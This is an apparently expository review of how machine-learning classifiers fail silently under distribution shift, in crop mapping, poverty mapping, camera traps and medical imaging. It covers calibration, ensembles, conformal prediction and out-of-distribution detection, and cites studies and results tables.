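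*Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping* (2026) tested how well crop-mapping models transfer between continents without local labels, using AlphaEarth's numerical summaries of a year of satellite data. The best macro-F1 scores were 0.48 and 0.61, far below those from training on local fields. Features based on a simple index of vegetation greenness transferred better than the AlphaEarth summaries. For a new region, the paper recommends labeling a few tens of fields per crop and training locally.

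### Poverty maps and who would miss out on aid

Poverty maps already cover countries without local training data. *Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* reports that the Relative Wealth Index covers 135 low- and middle-income countries, including some where the household survey that supplied its training data does not operate. Governments also use these maps. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) cites aid programmes in Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

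Models lose varying amounts of accuracy in new countries. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) lists one study in which R² fell from 0.70 to 0.61 in countries left out of training, and another, on Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda, in which it fell from 0.72–0.78 to 0.40–0.54. In *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, Marty and Duhaut (2024) trained models on 59 countries, and the models explained from 14% to 85% of the variation in wealth within a country.

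A model with a high R² can still misclassify many places as poor or not poor. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model to predict the wealth of African neighbourhoods from satellite images, with wealth scored from 0 to 100 by household possessions. Its R² was 0.75, about as good as any published. With the poverty line set at 20, the model classified 20% of poor neighbourhoods as not poor and 13% of the other neighbourhoods as poor. If aid followed this map, one poor neighbourhood in five would get nothing. The test kept training and test areas apart but did not leave out whole countries, so the errors could be worse in a country with no survey.

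Aiken and colleagues used a separate model for each of ten countries to study which places were at a disadvantage. The models ranked places by wealth less accurately within cities, within the countryside, or both, than they did across a whole country. This is because a city looks very different from a village from above, but a poor district of a city looks much like a better-off one.

This leads to two opposite errors. Model predictions tend to fall too close to the average, which makes poor villages look richer than they are. In a simulation of aid for the poorest fifth of places, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points too little in eight countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to living in a city, the map missed some of the urban poor, and rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Correcting the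 rural and urban averages usually reduced the first error but can make the second worse, and a government with no local wealth data cannot tell which error its map has.

Poverty maps can also misjudge poor communities in richer surroundings. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, mapped 13,985 small administrative units in Sri Lanka from satellite and mobile phone data. Errors were 10.8% higher in places whose wealth differed from their neighbours'. Compared with a stricter test on held-back areas, random splitting inflated the share of poor units that the model found by only 4.1 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in the central African forests. But the held-back areas could still border training areas and share phone masts with them.

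The training labels were also a problem in Sri Lanka, because they measured household possessions, while aid programmes often care about what people can afford to consume. Of the 25 divisions that were poorest by consumption, the possessions index identified 17, so even a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would miss the other eight.

Pettersson and colleagues' remedy is to let the model leave some neighbourhoods unclassified. Their method classified 69% of neighbourhoods, with each kind of error held to 5%, and left the rest for field workers to survey. The error guarantee holds only if the data used to set the limits resemble the places where the map will be used, so the researchers recommend a small, recent survey in each new region.

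### Camera traps at new sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that photographs passing animals. It records the same background thousands of times, so a model can learn to label a picture "deer" because it shows a particular fallen log that deer usually visit. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes an early example by Schneider and colleagues, whose best model scored 95.6% at the camera locations used in training and 68.7% at unseen ones. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, helped make this a standard test by scoring models on pictures from camera traps that supplied no training data.

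Recent models do much better at some sites than at others. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a foundation model that can name over 800,000 species, on pictures from 546 cameras without further training. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The conditions were favourable, because the model chose from a list of species expected at each camera and the researchers kept only pictures with one clearly detected species.

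Across 20 cameras, ordinary fine-tuning on each camera's earlier pictures lowered average accuracy on its later ones from 75.8% to 53.2%. A single camera records very few examples of most species, and the animals and background change with the seasons. A method designed for small, unbalanced datasets raised accuracy to 82.2%.

A model can also recognise the animals at a new site but lack the classes its users need. Fergus tested three models on 20,212 British pictures. His own, fine-tuned on 28 British classes, scored 88.8%, while two broader models, DeepFaune and SpeciesNet, scored 56.5% and 59.0%. DeepFaune, which a French consortium built, uses coarser classes, with only one for squirrels. When Fergus scored the models on those classes, DeepFaune reached 91.4%, slightly ahead of his own model. A British survey that needs only "squirrel" could use DeepFaune unmodified, but someone controlling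 invasive grey squirrels could not, because it doesn't distinguish them from native red squirrels, which are legally protected.

### What the successful transfers had in common

DeepFaune's transfer to Britain is one of several successes. *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being* reports that models trained on about 20,000 African villages explained 70% of the variation in village wealth in countries left out of training. Outside the growing season, even the mistimed crop maps kept 66–93% of their F1 score for classes such as open water and natural vegetation, because features such as lakes look similar all year. They kept only 12–19% for crop classes.

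In these cases, the features the model relied on were still present in the new setting. DeepFaune classifies only the part of the picture around the animal, which excludes most of the background, and a British fox looks like a French one. The wealth models were trained on many African countries, which probably made it harder for them to rely on the quirks of one. The models' outputs also meant the same thing in both places, at least at the level of detail used for scoring. This pattern comes from a handful of cases and hasn't been tested as a rule, and researchers could recognise the successes only because they had local labels. The wealth models' 70% comes from countries with surveys, and countries without them may differ in ways that affect accuracy, for example because of war.

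A modest number of local labels can be enough to adapt a good starting model. Fergus used 42,719 training pictures, but a tenth of them, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy on the British test. One such training run took about 22 minutes on a single graphics processor. Knowing beforehand which sites need this work is harder, and Jeon and colleagues list it as an open question.

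## Why the model's own confidence gives no warning

In the mistimed crop maps, accuracy at one Nebraska site more than halved while average confidence fell only slightly. A drop in confidence may therefore be too small to show users which new sites need local labels before they collect any.

### What softmax confidence measures

A neural network classifier first gives each class on its list a score, z, which can be any number. Softmax then converts the scores into confidences that add up to one. For class k,

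pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a leaf classifier covers three diseases, and a picture gets scores of 8, 2 and 1. The confidence in the first disease is

p₁ = e⁸ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹) = 2,981 / (2,981 + 7.4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.997

Suppose a model trained to recognise three leaf diseases gives them scores of 8, 2 and 1 for a picture. The softmax formula turns these scores into 99.7% confidence in the first disease. Any leaf with those scores gets 99.7%, whether it has that disease, a fourth disease or none. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so scores of −2, −8 and −9 also give 99.7%. The formula compares the listed diseases with one another and never compares the picture with the training pictures.

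A classifier can give higher confidence to a picture outside its training domain than to one inside it. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a classifier on five classes of apple leaf, where it reached 93% accuracy averaged over the classes. When Shah paired random apple leaves with random pictures of flowers, the flower got the higher confidence in 58% of pairs. Part of the problem seems to be that softmax forces the confidences for all the classes to add up to 100%, since replacing it with a separate yes-or-no output for each class cut the figure to 21% without reducing accuracy.

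Software that scores each finding separately can also be confidently wrong. The adult chest X-ray product tested on children works this way, and Agarwal and colleagues describe its scores as reflecting the tool's certainty. In two cases shown by Shin and colleagues, it gave a score of 88 to the healthy infant whose normal thymus it mistook for disease and 91 to a 17-month-old with pneumonia. A doctor couldn't have told the healthy child from the sick one by those scores. The developers had trained the software on 262,445 X-rays of adults, in whom the thymus has mostly shrunk away, so a similar shadow in the training data was more likely to be disease.

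### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network can become more confident as inputs become stranger. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This divides all possible inputs into regions, and within each region the class scores change linearly with the input.

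The outermost regions extend forever, so an input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually stays in one of them. From there, in almost every direction, the gap between the top two scores keeps growing and confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. A design whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples instead approaches equal confidence in every class.

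The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Values in tables often have no such limits. For example, the number for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is about 88 times larger in one common unit than in another, so a hospital that sends the wrong unit could put a patient's value far outside the range of the training data. For images, according to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), networks often use fine visual patterns as shortcuts, which makes them overconfident when a change of setting alters those patterns.

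### Why calibration does not carry over

Developers can correct overconfidence on familiar data. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant, T, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out labelled examples. With T = 3, the 99.7% above becomes 81%. The top class stays the same, so the diagnoses do not change.

The result is correct only on average, for one mix of cases. Suppose a sixth of the pictures with 90% confidence are blurred. The model is right on 98% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones, which averages 90%. At a new site with cheaper phones, half of the pictures with 90% confidence are blurred. The model is now right on 74% of them, but its confidence is still 90%.

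Studies from the 2010s found that neural networks were overconfident, and more so on data unlike their training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises two of them. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that temperature scaling, a method for correcting a network's confidence, worked well on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that such corrections were not enough when the data changed.

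*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks behave differently. It measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, three recent networks were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of pictures correctly and had a calibration error of 0.094. On a second collection gathered in the same way, where accuracy was lower, the recent networks' calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

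A model's average confidence can match its accuracy on new data partly because two errors cancel out. A network that is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77% is underconfident. If its accuracy falls to 77% and its average confidence stays at 77%, the two now match, but users have had no sign that accuracy fell.

Recalibrating on familiar data removes that margin of caution. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA, another of the recent networks, was worse calibrated after temperature scaling than before it. Recent networks also lost their advantage when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted ones. Calibration error again rose with classification error in every design. Hekler and colleagues attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, which a specialised medical model lacks.

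Those corruptions were artificial. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on mostly real changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and regions. For a single network, the most reliable remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary pictures. This improved calibration in the new settings but often worsened it in the original one, probably because no class is right for a texture, so the correction lowers confidence everywhere. That is safer, but it doesn't show a user which site has the problem.

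At worst, calibration can collapse. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kidney disease models on patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. Their calibration error was at most 0.022 on held-out patients, but between 0.68 and 0.76 on 97 patients in Boston. Only 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, so a model that diagnosed everyone with complete confidence would have an error of about 0.76. The test was deliberately harsh, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore.

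### Ensembles and Bayesian averaging

Another approach is to train several networks and see whether they agree. The members of a deep ensemble usually share a design and training data but start from different random numbers. Developers average their outputs and treat disagreement as uncertainty. Bayesian methods extend this to every possible setting of the network's adjustable numbers, w, and weight each setting by how plausible it is given the training data, D:

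p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it, and an ensemble is one rough approximation. Researchers hope that settings that fit the training data equally well will give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, which would lower the averaged confidence.

Using an ensemble of networks often helps. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than the individual networks, in both old and new settings. *probly* (2026) reports that ensembles are clearly better than a single network at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

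However, a closer approximation to the Bayesian formula can do worse. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Bayesian network that beat ordinary training by over 5 percentage points on clean images but got 44% right on heavily pixelated ones, compared with 69% for ordinary training. The paper illustrates the cause using handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to those pixels don't affect the fit to the training data. Ordinary training shrinks these weights towards zero, but Bayesian averaging leaves them random, so any brightness in the corners of a new picture adds noise to the prediction.

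A more basic weakness of ensembles is that their members can all learn the same shortcut. In the earlier example of tomato photographs where dim light coincided with late blight, five separately trained networks might all rely on brightness. For a healthy leaf on a cloudy day, they might give late blight between 97% and 99% confidence, with an average of 98% and almost no disagreement. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on artificial datasets where several features predicted the label perfectly, and the networks relied on the simplest one alone. *DIVE* (2024) notes that ensembles have failed to counteract this tendency.

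Sometimes a shortcut makes the members disagree. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes, gave each class its own background colour, and tested ensembles of three networks on plain pictures of zeros, a digit absent from training. The members mostly gave conflicting answers, each with nearly full confidence, so comparing them would have revealed the problem. However, the plain zeros lacked the colour cue, while clouds over a healthy tomato leaf produce the brightness cue, which leads every member to the same wrong answer.

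Many narrow models now start from a pretrained network, which can make ensembles less useful. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) warns that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to be too similar. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results from ensembles of fine-tuned networks, but drew the members from a pool built on several foundation models.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the correct one. A simple version has four steps.

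1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each one, compute an error score: 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. Sort the error scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, q. This is the quantile.
4. For a new input, include every label with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

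With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every disease with at least 15% confidence. A leaf with confidences of 60%, 30% and 10% gets a set of two diseases, and the leaf with 99.7% confidence in one disease gets a set of one.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new leaf comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets.

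Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change how probable they are. Patients from a different hospital usually don't meet this condition. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that changing only the frequency of each class can break it, because the prediction sets cover some classes more reliably than others.

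Eniolade's kidney models gave each patient a set of possible diagnoses, and these sets were meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. They did so for 80% to 98% of the held-out Indian patients but for only 21% to 25% of those in Boston. One model gave every Boston patient a set with a single diagnosis, which looks like certainty, but was right for only 24% of them.

### Coverage during COVID-19

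In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) ran a larger test with data from before and during the pandemic. Lee trained models to predict eight details of supply-chain orders, such as payment terms, with 50 models for each task and a coverage target of 90%. The training records came from before February 2020, the calibration records from February to July 2020, and the test records from later. The last column of the table shows how much a model depended on one input, measured as the share of its predictions that its most important input accounted for.

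| Predicted detail | Coverage, February–July 2020 (%) | Coverage after July 2020 (%) | Share of top input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8 | 13.7 | 54.2 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5 | 21.8 | 50.7 |
| Sales group | 83.6 | 12.4 | 47.3 |
| Shipping point | 91.2 | 72.7 | 48.8 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0 | 83.7 | 28.9 |
| Plant | 92.0 | 81.4 | 23.9 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5 | 87.0 | 23.7 |
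| Sales office | 99.9 | 99.9 | 42.6 |

The same disruption affected all eight tasks, but coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77.1 points. In the tasks with the largest losses, the prediction sets shrank as coverage fell, so a user who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have thought the models were improving.

Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results hardly tracked the loss of coverage (correlation of 0.19 or less). One reason may be that the tests were too easy to trigger. For example, order numbers barely overlapped between the training and test periods, which makes old and new records easy to tell apart. For one of the tests, Lee also counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, although the usual threshold is 0.1. A stricter threshold might have produced fewer alarms, but the weak correlation suggests it wouldn't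 have identified the tasks that lost the most coverage. With only eight tasks, that correlation is uncertain.

Dependence on a single input tracked the damage much better, with a correlation of 0.83. For shipping conditions and sales group, that input was the order number, which looks like a shortcut. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the correlation was 0.85, but it was much weaker when Lee replaced gradient-boosted trees with neural networks (0.43) or random forests (0.30). There was also an exception, since the sales office models lost nothing even though one input had a share of 42.6%. Dependence on a single input is therefore a reasonable warning sign for gradient-boosted trees only.

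Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the cut-off as correct answers arrive. It restored 47 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks. But the prediction sets for sales group then included 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups, so they gave almost no information. The method also needs a steady supply of correct answers, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

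### When reweighting restores the guarantee

Under pure covariate shift, developers can repair the guarantee without new labels. They weight each calibration example by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times as common that kind of input is in the new setting as in the old one. Then they compute the cut-off from the weighted error scores. If a sixth of the calibration pictures are blurred and half of the new ones are, each blurred picture gets a weight of 3 and each sharp one 0.6.

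This rests on three assumptions.

- The same input still has the same correct answer. In the census and traffic tables described earlier, most large losses came from changes in P(y | x), which violate this assumption.
- The weights are right. The exact guarantee assumes that developers know them, but in practice they have to estimate them from unlabelled inputs.
- The calibration set contains every kind of input found in the new setting. If it has no blurred pictures, no weight can make up for them.

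A similar correction for label shift weights examples by how much the frequency of their class has changed. It assumes that each class still looks the same.

Lee also cites a result by Barber and colleagues showing that when these assumptions fail, coverage falls by no more than the distance between the distributions of error scores in the old and new settings. But computing an error score requires the correct label, so a site without labels can't calculate this limit.

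The more dependable repair is to recalibrate the prediction sets on cases from the new setting, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends. Even 99 labelled local cases would restore the 90% guarantee for later cases from the same source. If the model does badly there, the sets will be large, which users will at least be able to see.

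## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Recalibrating on local cases requires labels, which a new site often lacks. Without them, the site can still check whether each input resembles the training data before trusting the model's answer. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection. With it, a leaf app could decline to diagnose a crop that was missing from its training data, and X-ray software built for adults could pass a baby's image to a radiologist.

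### Scores, cut-offs and decisions

A detector gives each input, x, a score, s(x), that should be higher the less x resembles the training data. To set a cut-off, the developer scores n familiar examples and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common rule, in which the developer chooses a false-alarm rate, α, and uses the score in position n(1 − α) as the cut-off. With 1,000 familiar examples and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score, and about 5% of later familiar inputs will score above it.

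When an input exceeds the cut-off, the software can give its answer with a warning, withhold the answer, or refer the case to a person. The area of applicability, which masks parts of a map, is one such detector.

Developers set a detector's cut-off using only familiar examples, so it controls false alarms but not misses. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches depends on what those inputs are.

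### Four common scores

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the maximum softmax probability, the share that softmax gives to the top class, to pick out both wrong answers and foreign inputs:

s(x) = −maxₖ pₖ

This method needs no extra training, but it has all the weaknesses of softmax. For example, a leaf with class scores of 8, 2 and 1 and a leaf with scores of −2, −8 and −9 both get a top probability of 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

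*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) keeps the information that softmax discards. Its score adds up the exponentials of the class scores, z, without dividing by the total:

s(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The first leaf now gets −8.0 and the second +2.0, so a cut-off can separate them. Training raises the score of the correct class, so a familiar input usually has at least one high score. An input with only low scores matches none of the patterns the network learned.

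Two other scores look one step further back. Before a network computes its class scores, it turns the input into a long list of numbers called features, e(x), and inputs that the network treats alike have similar features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest class, μ_c, using the Mahalanobis distance:

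s(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Multiplying by its inverse expresses distance in units of the usual spread. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A leaf 4 units from the class average on the first feature scores (4/1)² = 16, while a leaf 4 units away on the second scores (4/4)² = 1.

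The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms a single cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption. It rescales every list of features to length 1, giving z, and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k above 1, a single odd training picture cannot make a strange input look familiar.

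### Why generative likelihood can mislead

A generative model learns P(x), the distribution of the inputs. Flagging inputs with a low P(x) can miss foreign ones, though it seems the most direct way to find them. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower figure means a more likely picture, so the model rated the foreign pictures as much more likely. Two other types of generative model did the same. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely.

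Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to the averages and variances of the two collections. House-number pictures have similar average colours to the training pictures but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution. In high dimensions, the centre has the highest density but contains almost no data. If a picture consisted of 1,000 independent measurements that each followed a bell curve, the most likely picture would have the average value for every measurement. Real pictures would almost never look like that, because each would deviate on hundreds of them.

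In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that an input can be rare among familiar data without being likely to be foreign. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 1 is equally likely under either curve, while −3 is almost 3,000 times as likely under the familiar one. But −3 is rare even among familiar values, so a detector that flags inputs with low P(x), their probability density under the familiar curve, would flag −3 long before it flagged 1. The detector should instead use the ratio P(x | foreign) / P(x), but familiar data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

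### Far and near cases

To test a detector, researchers mix familiar and foreign inputs and see how well its score separates them. AUROC is the chance that a random foreign input scores above a random familiar one. Another common measure, FPR95, is the error rate on one group when the cut-off is set so that the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly, so lower is better.

Far cases differ from the training data in both content and appearance. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray fed into software for retinal photographs. Near cases share much of their content or appearance with the training data, such as a new crop variety or the same organ photographed at a new hospital. Near cases matter more for a repurposed model, because a person would usually notice a chest X-ray among retinal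 photographs.

Inputs close to the training data are much harder to detect than distant ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors on a network trained on ImageNet. On two collections close to ImageNet, maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 81% and 61%, and the paper's own method lowered these to 70% and 42%. On one collection further from ImageNet, the paper's method had an FPR95 of 15%.

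*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical classifiers. The first identifies dividing cells in images of tumour tissue, the second names surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and the third distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing in brain scans. The near cases were other tumours (some from dogs), other operations, and brain scans that showed strokes or tumours or were taken by CT instead of MRI. The table gives AUROC, with an extra column for cell images that differ from the training images mainly in the scanner used.

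| Score | Cells, new scanner | Cells, near | Surgery, near | Brain, near | Average, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

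The two scores based on the classifier's output did no better than guessing on average. In the surgical videos, the classifier's average confidence when it reported a "grasper" was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic operations on pigs. Feature distances did much better, but mainly on brain scans. They were only slightly better than guessing on cell images from a new scanner, the test most similar to using a model at a new hospital.

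Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the strong result in the last row is misleading. That detector also uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it detects a different scanner very well. It did much worse on a different tumour imaged by the same scanner at the same institution. At a new hospital, it might flag every image, including those the classifier would classify correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues also tuned the detectors on samples of the near cases, which a hospital would not have in advance.

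Results were more hopeful for Shah's apple-leaf classifier, which was often more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Replacing softmax with the energy score did not help (AUROC on flowers was 0.40, compared with 0.42 for softmax), but fine-tuning the network to give high energy to 1,600 unrelated pictures raised it to 0.95. Adding a sixth class for "anything else", trained on the same pictures, raised it to 0.999. Shah treats the sixth-class result as an upper limit because the method assumes labelled foreign pictures, but the energy fine-tuning used them too.

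However, Shah's test pictures were flowers, cars and textures. None showed a leaf from another crop or an apple leaf with an unlisted disease, so the results don't establish that the method would catch the mistakes a repurposed leaf app is most likely to make. How much a picture looks like a leaf to a person is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to reject, since most of Shah's detectors were about as good at rejecting cars as flowers.

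Features from large pretrained models may help detect inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2's features, used without tuning, beat those of the other foundation models it tested. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the familiar classes made detection worse on three of four datasets of unfamiliar inputs. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network for a narrow task may therefore weaken the features a detector needs.

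Developers of medical models rarely build in ways to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys classifiers that compare each medical image with stored typical examples. This design is well suited to detecting images that match none of the examples, but only four of the survey's 101 core studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) say they built the first benchmark that tests detectors on changed scanner settings for models that predict cancer survival from CT scans.

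### When detection is learnable

Better detectors may still appear, but any detector is limited in what it can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as its number of familiar examples grows, regardless of what the foreign inputs are or how common they are.

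They proved that this is impossible in general, because familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose a new disease produces leaves that look exactly like the healthy leaves in the training data, and a share α of the leaves in use have it. Accepting every leaf gives an error rate of α, and flagging every leaf gives 1 − α. The best rule is to accept them all if α is below one half and flag them all if it is above. Healthy training leaves, however many there are, contain no information about α, so the rule has to be chosen without knowing it. If the detector accepts every leaf and α is 90%, it is wrong 90% of the time, whereas flagging every leaf would have been wrong 10% of the time.

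The general condition behind this proof is that the lowest achievable error, R, must satisfy

min R(α) = (1 − α) · min R(familiar) + α · min R(foreign)

for every α. With the leaves, the right-hand side is zero, because one rule is perfect on familiar leaves and another is perfect on foreign ones. The left-hand side is the smaller of α and 1 − α, because no single rule is perfect on both.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because foreign inputs may lie in the gaps between training examples, arbitrarily close to them. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited flexibility, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that it remains true without that restriction. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the limits also remain when success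 is measured by AUROC.

Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection is learnable if a known minimum distance separates familiar from foreign inputs. A detector can do this by accepting only inputs within that distance of a training example, which amounts to setting a threshold on the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. It will never accept a foreign input, and with enough examples it will accept almost all familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the probability density of either one changes smoothly.

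This agrees with the benchmarks, since far cases have a wide gap and near cases may have none. However, the impossibility proofs concern the worst case, where one detector must succeed against every possible kind of foreign input. A leaf app in one district will receive only a few kinds. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations and not expect a universal one.

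### Novelty and error

Li and colleagues' criticism applies even where detection is possible in principle. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, and they argue that these are the wrong features for recognising anything else. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.54. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them nearly the same features. Gutbrod and colleagues found a similar problem in the surgical videos. Detectors often missed moderate smoke, probably because the network had learned features of the instruments and largely ignored the background.

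Scores based on confidence have a different fault, which is that they measure doubt about the correct class rather than novelty. A familiar ImageNet picture with several objects can leave the network uncertain, and such pictures were hard to tell from pictures of new classes (AUROC about 0.6). Unfamiliar pictures can also produce high confidence. When the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, detectors based on class scores accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks.

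Li and colleagues found problems with the usual remedies too. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be uncertain about unrelated pictures lowered its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10 percentage points, a serious drawback for a model about to be used at a new site.

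Increasing model size reduces the problem slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign pictures could not fully separate them, and its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. The classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might separate more, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. But real detectors have no labelled foreign examples, and the best ones Li and colleagues tested did worse than this classifier.

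One approach is to look for inputs the model is likely to get wrong, rather than inputs that are new. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a criterion by Averly and Chao that counts an input as foreign if the model in use misclassifies it, whether because of a new class or changed conditions. The same photograph could be foreign to one leaf classifier but not to another. *TrustLoRA* (2025) similarly aims to accept only inputs from known classes that the model classifies correctly.

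This seems the better goal for preventing silent failure, since a user needs to know whether the answer is wrong, not whether the picture is unusual. Novelty detectors often reject correct answers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that none of seven detectors could reject a large share of pictures from new classes without also rejecting many correctly classified pictures taken under changed conditions.

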